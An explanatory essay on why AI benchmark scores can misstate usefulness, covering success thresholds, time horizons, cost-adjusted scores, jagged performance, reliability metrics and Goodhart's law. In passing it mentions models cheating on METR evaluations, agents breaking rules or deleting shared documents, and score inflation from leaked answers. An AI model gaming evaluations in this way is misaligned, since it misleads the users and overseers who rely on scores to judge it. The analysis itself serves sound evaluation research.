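The same arithmetic was at the centre of a 2023 dispute over "emergent" abilities, which seemed to appear suddenly as language models grew larger. Rylan Schaeffer, Brando Miranda and Sanmi Koyejo argued that the abilities seemed sudden because of the choice of metric, according to Stanford's institute for human-centred AI (HAI). Suppose an answer consists of 20 tokens (words or pieces of words) and is marked correct only if every token is right. If a model's success rate per token climbs steadily from 80% to 90% to 99%, its score goes from 1% to 12% to 82%. *Two AI Metrics Diverged* (Fogelson, Brown and colleagues, 2026) later extended this reasoning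 to explain why benchmark scores in general tend to follow an S-shaped curve as developers use more computing power for training.

Schaeffer and his co-authors were objecting to a claim about how abilities grow, and the jump can still be real for users. Someone who needs a complete working answer gains little from a model that gets 18 of 20 tokens right and a great deal from one that gets all 20. The smooth metric is better for forecasting progress, but the abrupt one may better reflect how useful the model is to that user.

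### Full and partial credit

The same choice of metric often arises in benchmarks for agents. *OSWorld 2.0* (2026), from XLANG Lab, contains 108 computer tasks that take a skilled person a median of about 1.6 hours. In one, the agent files an expense claim. It has to follow a tutorial, find the right amount among messy receipts, respond to an email that arrives midway and ask the user about an inconsistency. A program then compares the final state of the computer with a list of checkpoints, which average about 27 per task. The partial score gives credit for each checkpoint met, but a task counts as complete only if the agent meets them all.

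Claude Opus 4.8, the best system in the original tests, had a partial score of 54.8% but completed only 20.6% of the tasks. *Qwen-CUA* (2026) reports a similar gap for two other models. *RSIAgent* (Zhu, Fan and colleagues, 2026) collects results for newer models, mostly from the developers' own reports.

| System | Partial score | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen-CUA | 48.4% | 18.5% |
| Qwen-CUA-Max | 53.3% | 21.2% |
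| Claude Opus 4.8 | 54.8% | 20.6% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 64.1% | 28.1% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 70.2% | 34.7% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 72.6% | not reported |

The rows may not be strictly comparable. Zhu and colleagues label their comparison as an 82-task version of the benchmark, but their figures for Opus 4.8 are identical to those for all 108 tasks. Even so, the two metrics show different rates of progress. From Opus 4.8 to Opus 5, both rise by about 15 points, which is a 28% increase in the partial score and a 69% increase in the number of tasks completed. An agent with a partial score of 70% still leaves about two thirds of the tasks unfinished.

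These results also show that an agent's successes at different steps are far from independent. If an agent met each of 27 checkpoints independently and completed 20.6% of tasks, its partial score would be about 94%. The actual partial score is 54.8%, which means that successes cluster, with the agent completing some tasks and missing much of others. Completion still falls towards zero on the longest tasks, while partial scores stay high. *OSWorld 2.0* traces many failures to dropped constraints, missed messages and skipped checks, and finds that agents use under 7% of their budget to detect and repair their own errors.

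Which metric is closer to usefulness depends on what the user can do with unfinished work. A video editor may find a 70% finished project useful, because they can see what is left and know how long it will take. An expense claim with a wrong amount may be less useful than no claim, and the user has to find the mistake before correcting it.

### One model, two time horizons

The time horizon is measured in human working time rather than on a 0-to-100 scale, but its value depends on the success rate a user requires. In *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, METR, a non-profit research organisation, estimates how long human experts need for more than a hundred tasks, mostly in software, and fits a curve that gives a model's chance of success at each task length. The 50% horizon is the task length at which that chance is 50%, and the 80% horizon is the length at which it is 80%.

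According to Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*, which transcribes the underlying data file, Claude Opus 4.6 has a 50% horizon of about 12 hours and an 80% horizon of about 70 minutes. A programmer with the bookkeeper's break-even rate could therefore profitably delegate tasks of up to about 70 minutes without checking them. One whose break-even rate is 50% could go up to 12 hours. (This assumes that gains, losses and costs all grow in proportion to the length of the task, which leaves the break-even rate unchanged.)

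The choice of success rate might also affect which model looks better. Gemini 3.1 Pro has a 50% horizon of about 6.4 hours, roughly half that of Opus 4.6, but its 80% horizon is longer, at about 90 minutes. This reversal is uncertain because the 95% confidence intervals for the 80% horizons are wide, running from 27 to 170 minutes for Opus 4.6 and from 52 to 159 minutes for Gemini. The gap between a single model's two horizons is much clearer. For six models released between November 2025 and April 2026, the 80% horizon was four to ten times shorter than the 50% horizon, and the two confidence intervals did not overlap for any model.

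If tasks were chains of independent steps with a constant error rate, the 80% horizon would be only about three times shorter than the 50% horizon, because log 0.5 / log 0.8 is 3.1. The gap should be larger if tasks of the same length differ in difficulty, and METR reports that GPT-5 always solved about a third of the tasks near its 50% horizon and never solved another third.

The 50% horizon is still useful for measuring progress. METR finds very similar trends at 50% and 80%, so if one horizon doubles, the other probably doubles too. The headline figure overstates the length of task most users can safely hand over, but it does not seem to overstate the rate of improvement. But the file contains none of the newest models, METR considers measurements above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks, and cheating by models can further distort a horizon.

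### Counting nines

For some purposes even 80% is far too low. A July 2026 note by METR on ways to measure agents' abilities observes that going from 95% to 100% can be far more valuable than going from 40% to 45%. One way to reflect this is to count "nines":

number of nines = −log₁₀(1 − p)

A success rate of 90% has one nine, 99% has two and 99.9% has three. Each additional nine means a tenth as many failures, and the number of nines has no upper limit.

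Counting the nines in a success rate is not automatically a better measure of usefulness. If the bookkeeper delegates without checking, going from 90% to 99% adds $3.60 per batch, while going from 99% to 99.9% adds only 36 cents. Another nine is worth as much as the last one only if it lets the user do something new, such as run longer tasks without supervision. In a chain of independent steps, an agent that fails at 10% of steps has an even chance of completing about 7 in a row. At a failure rate of 1%, that rises to 69 steps, and at 0.1% to about 690. Each additional nine therefore lets the agent work unattended for roughly ten times as many steps.

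Ordinary benchmarks are poor at distinguishing between very high success rates. On a test with 1,000 questions, success rates of 99% and 99.9% differ by nine answers, so a handful of faulty questions could hide a tenfold reduction in failures. In an average of ten such tests, the same improvement on one of them adds less than a tenth of a point. METR doesn't publish a 99% time horizon for similar reasons. Measuring one would require many more tasks, they would have to be very short, and a few broken ones would affect the result much more than at a lower success rate.

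### Adding cost to the score

So far *p* has been a fixed property of the system, but many systems do better when the user pays for more computation. METR's July 2026 note therefore describes each system by a curve, *s*(*x*), which gives its score at every level of spending *x*. Most published results give the score at only one level, which is adequate if the curve is nearly flat but can mislead if the score keeps rising with spending.

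The note's expenditure-adjusted score deals with this by asking how much a user values both points and money. If U(s, x) is the user's utility from score *s* at expenditure *x*, the adjusted score *ŝ* satisfies

U(ŝ, 0) = max over x of U(s(x), x)

The user picks the best level of spending, and *ŝ* is the score that would be equally good if it were free. Suppose system A scores 60 for $1, 75 for $5 and 85 for $20, while system B scores 65, 72 and 74 for the same amounts. If one point is worth $1 to the user, A's best option is 75 points for $5, an adjusted score of 70, and B's is 72 points for $5, or 67. If a point is worth only 20 cents to a second user, each dollar offsets five points, so both systems are best at $1. A's adjusted score is then 55 and B's is 60. A leaderboard that allows $20 per task would show A ahead by 11 points, although the second user should choose B.

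Other measures in the note compare the system with people. One of them, the expenditure saving, is the most money someone could save, at any level of spending, by using the system instead of paying a human to reach the same score. If the largest gap occurs where the system reaches for $5 a score that would cost $60 in human labour, the expenditure saving is $55. This is close to a direct measure of utility, but it requires data on human performance at many levels of effort, and the note sets aside the practical difficulty of collecting that data. The note also doesn't recommend any one measure over the others.

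A simpler way to include cost is cost-of-pass, which Erol, El and colleagues (2025), in *Cost-of-Pass*, define as the expected cost of obtaining one correct answer:

cost-of-pass = cost per attempt / success rate

If attempts are independent, a system that succeeds 20% of the time needs five attempts on average to produce a correct answer. At 10 cents per attempt, a correct answer costs 50 cents on average. A system that succeeds 90% of the time at $1 per attempt costs $1.11 per correct answer, so the weaker system is cheaper. If a system never succeeds, its average cost per correct answer, or cost-of-pass, is infinite.

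But the formula leaves out the user's effort to check each answer. If checking each attempt costs $3, the weak system's cost per correct answer rises to ($0.10 + $3) / 0.2, or $15.50, and the strong one's to $4.44. Cost-of-pass is therefore a good guide when a program can test answers for almost nothing, but not when a person has to read them.

### When a system is already good enough

Beyond some level, a better system adds little because the task is already done. Erol and colleagues compared ten models from 2024 and early 2025, assuming that a human expert would handle any problem for which that was cheaper. For adding two-digit numbers, the small model Llama-3.1-8B cost about $0.00005 per correct answer, while OpenAI's reasoning model o1 cost about $0.019, nearly 400 times as much. On the grade-school problems of GSM8K, the ten models' costs all lay between 11 and 22 cents. On problems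 from AIME, a difficult mathematics competition, the cost was $15.33 with Llama-3.1-8B but only $2.03 with o3-mini. Stronger models were worth their price only on the hard problems. The models are now old and prices have changed, but a stronger model will still add little on any task that a cheap model already does nearly perfectly.

Whether the curve flattens also determines whether cheap models can catch up with the best ones. Fogelson and colleagues imagine frontier developers who increase their spending on computing power exponentially and others who spend a constant amount. Both benefit from better hardware and algorithms. They prove that on any metric with an upper limit, such as a percentage, the gap between the two groups' scores eventually shrinks to zero because both approach the same ceiling. On a metric without a limit, the gap persists unless the metric grows extremely slowly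 (more slowly than the logarithm of the logarithm of computing power).

The gap between two models can shrink in success rate while it grows in the length of task they can complete. Suppose the frontier model's error rate per step falls from 20% to 5% to 1.25% over two years, while the cheap model's falls from 40% to 20% to 10%. The gap in success rate per step shrinks from 20 points to about 9, but the gap in the number of steps each model has an even chance of completing grows from about 2 to nearly 50. Fogelson and colleagues find the same pattern when they extrapolate from METR's data. The frontier's lead in time horizon keeps growing, while its lead in success rate on tasks of a fixed length eventually declines.

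They illustrate the effect on users with two software engineers. One checks a coding agent's work every few hours and wants each piece to be correct. Since no success rate can exceed 100%, this engineer will find less and less difference between cheap and frontier models as models improve. The other wants to hand over ever longer tasks at a tolerable error rate, and will keep benefiting from the frontier model.

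The theorems concern the distant future, and the paper warns that frontier models may pull ahead for a long time before any convergence. They also assume that every developer shares in algorithmic progress, but secrecy could slow its spread. Above all, they don't show which metric matches a given user's needs. For example, chess programs have no obvious limit to their strength, but the paper notes that any cheap smartphone can now beat a world champion. Someone who only wants to beat human players therefore has no use for a stronger program, though someone who enters contests between programs does.

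### Many users at once

Each user has their own threshold, so averaging across a population may largely smooth the thresholds out. Suppose users' break-even rates are spread evenly from 0% to 100%, and each user gains 40 cents per task for every percentage point by which the success rate exceeds their own break-even rate. The average benefit at success rate *p* is then 20*p*² dollars per task, which is $5.00 at 50%, $11.25 at 75%, $12.80 at 80% and $16.20 at 90%. The improvement from 50% to 75%, which was worth nothing to the bookkeeper working without checks, is worth an average of 25 cents per point across the population. The improvement from 80% to 90% is worth 34 cents per point, so the benefit still grows faster at higher success rates, but without a sudden change at any one rate.

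Usefulness can be exactly proportional to the score if benefit is measured differently. Alpay and Alpay assume that people adopt an agent for a task if and only if the payoff is positive, and they measure the long-run total benefit by the share of tasks with a positive payoff. If break-even rates are evenly spread, each additional percentage point of success adds another 1% of tasks, although the decision about any single task is all or nothing. The same reasoning applies to a large organisation with thousands of different tasks. A score could therefore track the benefit to an economy or a big company fairly well but be of little use to an individual employee.

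This defence of the score depends on how break-even rates are spread among users, which cannot be derived from any of these models. Rates might cluster because users face the same costs, for example if every firm in an industry pays a similar penalty for an error. If all the rates lay between 95% and 99%, an improvement from 50% to 90% would benefit nobody who delegates without checking, and most of the total benefit would come from the last few percentage points.

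## Why can two systems with the same average be worth different amounts?

The payoff formula uses the same success rate *p* for every task a user might delegate. But a published score is an average, and a system may do much better on some of the tasks behind it than on others. In the bookkeeper's case, a success gains $10, an unnoticed failure loses $30 and delegating costs $2, so a task that is certain to succeed is worth $8 and one that is certain to fail loses $32.

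Suppose her work consists of ten equally common types of task, and she can choose between two systems that both succeed 80% of the time overall. The uneven system always succeeds on eight types and always fails on two. The even system succeeds 80% of the time on every type. If she knows the uneven system's weak types, she can do those by hand and delegate the rest, which earns her an average of 0.8 × $8, or $6.40, per task. If she can't tell the types apart and delegates everything, she loses an average of 0.2 × $32, which cancels the $6.40 gain. The even system also earns her nothing, and learning more about the task types wouldn't help, because its success rate on every type is exactly her break-even rate of 80%.

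An even system would have to succeed 96% of the time to earn her $6.40 per task. A lower-scoring system could also earn her more than some even systems with higher averages. One that always succeeds on six types of task and always fails on the other four averages only 60%, but it earns her $4.80 per task if she knows which types are which.

In general, a user who knows the success rate *pᵢ* for each type *i* earns

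average of max(u(pᵢ), 0) over all types

whereas a user who knows only the average rate earns max(u(average of pᵢ), 0). The first amount is never smaller, because the informed user can decline exactly the types that would lose money. So the value of the average is not the average of the values. The two amounts differ only if some types are worth delegating and others are not.

Checking is a partial substitute for this knowledge. The $3 check that catches 90% of failures is worth $2.40 per task at an 80% success rate, whichever system she uses, so knowing the uneven system's weak types is worth $4 more per task than checking everything. She could find them by trying each type once. Eight successes would earn $64 and two failures would cost $64, so she would break even, provided she found out about the failures. But if the system succeeded 95% of the time on eight types and 20% on the other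 two, the average would still be 80% and one trial of each type would no longer be enough to identify the weak ones.

### Gans's model of jagged intelligence

In *A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence* (2026), the economist Joshua Gans builds this problem into a theory of when people adopt AI. He assumes that users see a global signal of quality, such as a benchmark average, but care about local reliability, meaning how well the system does on their own task. The title adapts "jagged intelligence", the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy's term for uneven performance across tasks.

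In the model, tasks lie along a line, with similar tasks close together. Each task has a number as its correct answer, and this number varies randomly along the line, so that the answers to distant tasks tend to differ more than the answers to neighbouring ones. The system knows the answers at scattered points. Between two known points it draws a straight line from one answer to the other. For a task at distance *a* from the known point on one side and *b* from the known point on the other, the expected squared error is

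error = ab / (a + b)

The error is zero at a known point and largest in the middle of a gap, and it averages one sixth of the gap's length. Using the system on a task is worth 1 − error/*q* to the user, and not using it is worth 0. Here *q* is the largest error the user can tolerate, which is small when the stakes are high or the output is hard to check.

Users experience more error than the average gap would suggest, because more of their tasks fall in long gaps. Gans compares the system to a bridge made of alternating spans of 2 and 8 metres, where the long spans sag dangerously. The average span is 5 metres, but 80% of the walk across is on long spans, so the average weighted by distance walked is 0.2 × 2 + 0.8 × 8, or 6.8 metres. Statisticians call this the inspection paradox. If the known points are scattered at random with density *λ*, the average gap has length 1/*λ*, but the gap containing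 a randomly chosen task has average length 2/*λ*. The average error that users experience is therefore 1/(3*λ*), twice the 1/(6*λ*) that an evaluation would give if it weighted every gap equally.

A blind user, who can't see the error on any particular task, has to use the system for everything or for nothing. Blind adoption pays only if the average experienced error is tolerable:

q ≥ 1/(3λ)

Gans combines the two quantities into a reliability ratio, R = 3*λq*, so the condition becomes R ≥ 1. Above that threshold the blind user earns 1 − 1/R per task. An informed user, who sees the expected error before each task, uses the system only where the error is below *q*. Gans's formula for the informed user's payoff gives these values, on a scale where an answer with no error is worth 1:

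| Reliability ratio R | Blind user earns | Informed user earns |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0 (does not adopt) | 0.18 |
| 1 | 0 | 0.34 |
| 2 | 0.50 | 0.55 |
| 4 | 0.75 | 0.75 |

Knowing where the errors lie is most valuable at the threshold. Below it, the informed user benefits from a system that the blind user is right to reject. Far above it, so few tasks are worth avoiding that the knowledge adds almost nothing. Real users would fall between the two columns, since any signal they have about a task's difficulty is noisy.

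Gans represents scaling (more data, more computing power and better engineering) as an increase in *λ*. Doubling *λ* halves the average error, and no task gets worse. But an improvement that leaves R below 1 is worth nothing to a blind user. Scaling also leaves the relative unevenness unchanged. If the bridge's builders double the number of supports in every span, the spans shrink to 1 and 4 metres, but the walker still spends 80% of the distance on the long ones. The average can therefore rise while failures surprise users as much as before, although each failure is smaller.

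Targeted improvement works differently because its effect depends on which span is split. Suppose the builders can add only one support to each pair of spans. Splitting the 8-metre span in half reduces the average span underfoot from 6.8 metres to 3.6, while splitting the 2-metre span reduces it only to 6.6. The plain average falls from 5 metres to 3.3 in both cases, so someone who saw only the plain average couldn't tell which span the builders had split.

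Gans doesn't fit this theory to data on real systems. As evidence that performance is jagged, he cites a field experiment in which AI helped management consultants with some realistic tasks but made their work worse on others that looked similar. The general argument about informed and blind users requires little more than this jaggedness. The claim that users experience *more* error than benchmarks report is less secure, because it depends on how benchmark designers and users choose tasks. The factor of two holds if known points are completely random, the benchmark weights every gap equally, and users' tasks arrive evenly along the line. The discrepancy would vanish if benchmark designers drew tasks the same way users do. It could also reverse, since designers often choose hard questions to separate the best models, and developers have reason to collect the most data on the tasks people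 bring most often. The model also assumes that upgrades never break something that used to work, which would make a user's knowledge of a system's weak spots out of date.

Users can be slow to learn where a system works. Gans shows that this learning takes longer when tasks vary in many ways at once or when reliability changes abruptly between similar tasks. People who have learned to avoid using a system for some kinds of task may also not notice when a new version gets better at them, and so may not benefit from the improvement.

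### Measuring reliability apart from accuracy

The example and the model both suggest measuring how a system's successes and failures are distributed, as well as how many there are. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, do this for agents, borrowing ideas from fields such as aviation and nuclear power. They propose twelve metrics in four dimensions:

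| Dimension | Question | Metrics |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency | Does the agent behave the same way when it repeats a task? | Outcome; types of action; order of actions; use of resources |
| Robustness | Does it still work when conditions change? | Tool failures; changed data formats; reworded instructions |
| Predictability | Does its confidence indicate whether it will be right? | Calibration; discrimination; Brier score |
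| Safety | Does it break rules, and how much harm follows? | Compliance; severity of harm |

The Princeton team tested 15 models on two benchmarks. In GAIA, an agent answers questions by searching the web and using other tools. In τ-bench, the agent deals with simulated customers, for example by changing airline bookings under a company's rules. The team ran each task repeatedly, then reran the tasks with reworded instructions, rearranged data or deliberate tool failures. After each task, they asked the agent to rate its confidence from 0 to 100. Another language model judged whether the agent had broken any rules.

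The metric closest to the bookkeeper's problem is outcome consistency. If *pₜ* is the share of runs in which the agent succeeds on task *t*, then

outcome consistency = average of (2pₜ − 1)² over all tasks

Each task contributes (2*p* − 1)², where *p* is the agent's chance of success on that task. This equals 1 if the agent always succeeds or always fails, and 0 if it succeeds half the time. The formula is derived by dividing the variance of the outcome, *p*(1 − *p*), by its maximum of 0.25 and subtracting the result from 1.

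The uneven system has an outcome consistency of 1, because its success rate on every type is either 100% or 0%. The even system's is (2 × 0.8 − 1)², or 0.36, so the metric distinguishes two systems with the same accuracy. Over five attempts at the same task, the uneven system would succeed at least once 80% of the time and all five times 80% of the time. For the even system, those figures would be 99.97% and 33%. Princeton's *Key Findings*, a summary page for the project, reports a substantial gap of this kind for every model tested.

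Rabanser and colleagues found that accuracy rose steadily across 24 months of model releases, while overall reliability improved only slightly. Trends differed across the dimensions of reliability. Newer models broke fewer rules, and most models still performed well when tools failed or formats changed. Rewording the instructions had little effect on most leading models' performance on τ-bench but sharply reduced several models' performance on GAIA. Outcome consistency remained low, and smaller models were often as consistent as larger ones, or more so. Agents tended to choose similar kinds of action from run to run, but in a different order.

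The results on predictability matter most to someone deciding when to delegate. An agent is well calibrated if tasks on which it reports 80% confidence succeed about 80% of the time. It discriminates well if it reports higher confidence on the tasks it gets right than on those it gets wrong. If the uneven system reported 80% confidence on every task, it would be perfectly calibrated, but its confidence would not help the bookkeeper identify which types to avoid. Gans calls his informed user "calibrated", but that user needs discrimination as well. Calibration improved in newer models, but discrimination stagnated or got worse on GAIA. On τ-bench, most models' confidence distinguished successes from failures no better than chance, and only Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.7 did modestly better. Users of the models in this study would therefore mostly have had to find the weak spots themselves.

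### How well do these metrics capture value?

The reliability score is itself an aggregate, an equally weighted average of consistency, robustness and predictability, so it raises the same questions as any other index. Two ninths of the score comes from resistance to tool failures and to changed formats, which had little room to rise because most models were already close to the ceiling on both. Points of accuracy and points of reliability are also different units, so a flatter line on the reliability chart doesn't by itself show that reliability matters less to developers or is harder to improve. The results for individual metrics, such as the stagnant discrimination on GAIA, are better evidence.

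Rabanser and colleagues describe their metrics as independent of raw accuracy, but outcome consistency is only partly independent of it. A system with an average success rate of *p* can't have an outcome consistency below (2*p* − 1)². This minimum is 0 at an average of 50%, 0.36 at 80% and 0.81 at 95%, so the even system is as inconsistent as a system that averages 80% can be. The minimum also rises as accuracy falls from 50% towards zero, because constant failure is consistent. A weak model can therefore look consistent and become less so as it starts to succeed occasionally, which may account for some of the missing progress. With only five runs per task, the even system's measured consistency would average about 0.49 instead of 0.36, because a few runs can agree by luck.

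The paper also responds to the objection that a sufficiently capable model will be reliable anyway. A model that never fails is trivially consistent, but the paper argues that current agents are far from that point on realistic tasks. Two models that sometimes fail can have the same accuracy and still behave very differently, as in the equal-average example.

Users don't always want consistency. The authors accept that someone using an agent to brainstorm may prefer varied answers, and they suggest leaving out metrics that don't fit the purpose. A stronger reservation is that, in ordinary work, consistent failures help only if the user can anticipate them. The bookkeeper who can't tell the types apart therefore gets nothing from the uneven system, despite its perfect consistency.

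When checking is free, inconsistency can be an advantage, and the ranking of the two systems can reverse. Suppose a program could test every answer instantly and catch every error. The bookkeeper could then rerun the even system until it succeeded, which would take 1.25 attempts on average if attempts are independent. She would earn $10 − 1.25 × $2, or $7.50 per task. She would earn only $6.40 per task from the uneven system, because it would fail on the same two types however often she tried.

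The size of a score difference may also be a poor guide to its value. The study summarises predictability with the Brier score, which here is 1 minus the average squared gap between the stated confidence and the outcome (1 for success, 0 for failure). If the uneven system reports 80% confidence on everything, it scores 0.84. If it reports 100% on its strong types and 0% on its weak ones, it scores 1. The 0.16 difference is worth $6.40 per task to a bookkeeper who relies on the stated confidence and doesn't check.

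The safety metrics measure how bad a failure is, which outcome consistency does not. The paper describes two hypothetical file-management agents that both succeed 80% of the time. One occasionally misnames a folder, and the other occasionally deletes shared documents. The paper leaves safety out of its overall score because an average could hide a rare catastrophe.

The choice of benchmarks limits the findings more than the choice of metrics does. The two benchmarks cover few of the things people do with agents, as the authors acknowledge, and each ran with only one harness. The team used only 26 tasks from τ-bench, because earlier researchers had found grading errors in others. Calibration was markedly better on the cleaned set than on the full one, since an agent that solves a task correctly looks overconfident if the answer key is wrong. But 26 tasks are a small sample. If an agent always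 succeeded or always failed at each task, a score of 80% would have a standard error of about 8 percentage points, and rerunning the same tasks would not reduce it.

Other choices could bias the results in either direction. The team set the models' temperature, which controls randomness, to zero where possible, and this may make agents look more consistent than they are in ordinary use. A different harness might make them more or less reliable. Developers have released stronger models since the study. The study shows that better accuracy did not reliably bring better consistency or self-knowledge in these agents, and it provides a method for testing newer ones. It can't establish how large the gap is across real work.

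Unreliability does less harm when someone checks the output, as the bookkeeper did. The authors point out that coding assistants spread widely despite being unreliable because a programmer reviews their suggestions first, a safeguard that an unattended customer-service system lacks.

### The mix of tasks and the mix of users

The bookkeeper's ten types of task were equally common. If a benchmark gives each type the same weight, its average of 80% is also her own success rate with the uneven system. For someone with a different mix of work, it isn't:

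success rate for a user = sum of (share of the user's tasks × success rate) over all types

| Weak types' share of the user's work | Success rate | Delegates everything | Avoids the weak types |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 100% | $8.00 | $8.00 |
| 20% | 80% | $0.00 | $6.40 |
| 50% | 50% | −$12.00 | $4.00 |

All three users see the same published score, and the even system would succeed 80% of the time for each of them. A benchmark score reliably predicts a user's success rate only if the benchmark's mix of tasks is similar to the user's own or the system performs about equally well on everything. Designers may choose tasks because they are easy to mark or because data are available, and many kinds of paid work appear in no major benchmark.

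Developers often report an AI weather model's accuracy as an average over the whole globe, so an error over the middle of the Pacific counts as much as an equal error over the wind farms of the North Sea. An electricity company could reasonably prefer a model that forecasts North Sea winds better, even if its global average is worse.

A user who has results for each type of task can replace the benchmark's weights with their own, which isn't possible with only the overall average. But the success rate for a type with only a few test questions is very uncertain.

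Averages can also hide differences between people who bring the same task. Suppose a system succeeds 85% of the time for 90% of its users and 35% of the time for the other 10%. The overall rate is again 80%. With the bookkeeper's payoffs, delegating without checks earns users in the larger group $2 per task and costs those in the smaller group $18. If a new version raised the larger group's rate to 88% and cut the smaller group's to 15%, the overall score would rise to 80.7%.

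Ethayarajh and Jurafsky complain that leaderboards give no credit for serving different groups equally well. Rabanser and colleagues note that only a perfectly accurate classifier is automatically fair, because it makes no errors that could affect one group more than another. They didn't compare groups of users, but their rewording test suggests one way error rates could differ between groups. Some of the reworded instructions imitated how people really type, with typos, abbreviations and sentence fragments. If accuracy falls on instructions like these, people who habitually write that way will get worse results than the published score implies.

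Such a failure is harder to work around than a weak type of task. The bookkeeper can do the two weak types herself and delegate the rest, but a member of the poorly served group faces a low success rate on everything and may have no option except to check the output or stop using the system. The failure is also easy to miss. In a test of 1,000 tasks with 100 from the smaller group, the group's 35% success rate would have a standard error of about 5 percentage points, which is precise enough to reveal a gap of 50 points, but only if the testers recorded which group each task came from. A benchmark that consists only of tidy, standard prompts may include nobody from the smaller group.

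## What happens to the score when developers aim at it?

The problems described so far could arise even if developers never looked at benchmarks before releasing a model. In practice, developers watch scores closely because a high place on a leaderboard brings publicity and customers. Goodhart's law predicts that this will tend to weaken the link between score and usefulness, but it doesn't explain how or by how much. Manheim and Garrabrant list four mechanisms: regressional, extremal, causal and adversarial. Some only shrink a leader's advantage by a predictable fraction, while others can leave users worse off as the score rises.

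### Regressional: high scores are partly luck

A score reflects how useful a model is, but also things that have nothing to do with usefulness, such as which questions happened to be on the test. The simplest way to write this is

score = utility + error

Here utility is the average gain for some group of users, expressed in score points. The error averages zero and is independent of utility. Because of that independence, the variance of the score is the sum of the two variances, and the covariance of score and utility is just the variance of utility. The best straight-line prediction of utility from the score has a slope equal to the covariance divided by the variance of the score, so

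expected lead in utility = lead in score × Var(utility) / (Var(utility) + Var(error))

where a lead is a model's distance above the average model. If the two variances are equal, the lead halves. A model that scores 10 points above average is then, on average, only 5 points more useful than the average model. The fraction is also the square of the correlation between score and utility, so a correlation of 0.9 preserves 81% of a lead and a correlation of 0.5 preserves 25%.

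*Embedded Agency* (2019), which Garrabrant co-wrote, gives the example of drafting basketball players by height alone. Tall players may be better than average, but the tallest is probably not the best. The paper calls this form of Goodhart's law the easiest to beat, since the remedy is to "just use Bayes", which here means shrinking each lead by the fraction above. If the same fraction applies to every model, their order doesn't change, and the top scorer is still the best choice. The order can change when some scores are noisier than others. A 10-point lead that shrinks by half becomes 5 points, while an 8-point lead on a less noisy score, where 80% survives, becomes 6.4.

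The error may not be independent of utility. The richest developers, for example, might both build the best models and prepare most thoroughly for the tests. Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, give the corresponding fraction when utility and error are normally distributed with covariance *c*:

(Var(utility) + c) / (Var(utility) + Var(error) + 2c)

If utility has a variance of 4 and the error a variance of 1, 80% of a lead in score carries over to utility on average when the two are independent. The share falls to 71% if their correlation is 0.5. It rises to 100% if the correlation is −0.5, because the error then tends to lower the scores of more useful models.

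### Publishing the best of many variants

A developer can increase the part of a score that is due to luck by testing several variants of a model and publishing only the best result. Suppose ten variants are equally good and each score has a random error with a standard deviation of one point. The best of the ten will appear, on average, about 1.5 points better than it is. The average overstatement is about 0.6 points with two variants, 2.0 with 27 and 2.2 with 50. Users gain nothing from these extra points, because the variants in this example are all equally good.

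On a fixed set of questions, the effect would usually be smaller than if the variants' errors were independent. Variants of one model tend to get the same questions right and wrong, so they share much of the same luck.

In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) documented this kind of selection on Chatbot Arena, a public ranking of AI models. Visitors submit a prompt and vote for the better of two anonymous models' answers. A statistical model converts the votes into an Arena Score, which is similar to an Elo rating. The operator let developers test several unreleased variants at once and did not publish scores for variants they chose not to release. The researchers counted 27 private variants that Meta tested between January and March 2025, all shortly before it released its Llama 4 models. Over the same period, they counted 10 from Google and none from academic laboratories.

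Singh and colleagues simulated the benefit with variants whose average score was 1200. Their paper reports the result inconsistently, as a gain of about 100 points from 10 variants in one passage and about 50 points from 20 in another. They also ran a real test, submitting two identical copies of a model from the company Cohere under different names. The copies scored 1052 and 1069, with four other models ranked between them. Two different variants of a larger Cohere model scored 1059 and 1097, with nine models between them.

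LMArena, which operates Arena, disputed much of this in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup*. It objected that the size of the simulated gain depends on a spread the researchers chose rather than on Arena's data. By LMArena's own analysis, a developer who tests 50 variants gains about 11 points after 3,000 votes, and the gain fades as new votes arrive. LMArena also said that its policy had been public since March 2024 and that any developer could submit as many variants as the site had room for. Still, if a developer had tested more than 10 variants in parallel, LMArena planned to label the score "provisional" until 2,000 new votes had come in after release.

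LMArena is right that the two identical copies had overlapping confidence intervals. Each score had a margin of roughly 20 points either way. If these were 95% intervals, the standard errors were about 10 points, and chance alone would produce a gap of 17 points or more about a quarter of the time. But this doesn't answer the complaint, because a developer who keeps the best of several results is exploiting random variation. With standard errors of that size, the best of 27 equally good variants would appear about 20 points too good at that stage, which is more than LMArena's estimate and far less than the larger of the two simulated figures.

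New votes reduce this bias. If the old votes still count, a bias of 11 points after 3,000 votes drops to 5.5 after another 3,000 and to about 1 after 27,000 more. A fixed benchmark collects no new data, so a lucky result on it remains until somebody writes new questions.

When the variants really differ, the developer also selects the one that voters like best, and fresh votes won't remove that advantage. LMArena considers this a benefit, arguing that a good benchmark should help developers find their best model. Whether users benefit depends on how closely voters' preferences match what helps people with their work. The programmer Simon Willison, commenting on an earlier reply from LMArena, objected that letting companies hide their other scores rewards gaming and deprives the public of useful information about those companies.

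Singh and colleagues recommend publishing every score, including those of private variants, and limiting each developer to perhaps three variants at a time. The paper acknowledges that several of the researchers work for Cohere, which competes on the leaderboard.

### Extremal: the link can break at the top

Extremal Goodhart occurs when optimisation pushes models beyond the range in which score and usefulness were correlated. A score that predicts usefulness very well among ordinary models can then be a poor guide to the highest scorers.

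Imagine a very large pool of candidate models whose utility is spread evenly from 0 to 50. For 999 in every 1,000, the score equals the utility. The remaining one saw the answers during training, which adds 50 points to its score whatever its utility. Across the whole pool, score and utility have a correlation of 0.99. A buyer who picks at random from the highest scorers would do as follows:

| Share of the pool the buyer picks from | Average utility |
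|---|---|
| All | 25.0 |
| Top 50% | 37.5 |
| Top 10% | 47.3 |
| Top 1% | 47.3 |
| Top 0.2% | 37.5 |
| Top 0.1% | 25.0 |

Requiring a higher score helps a buyer at first. But every model in the top 0.1% is there because of leaked answers, so a buyer who accepts only those models does no better than one who ignores the scores.

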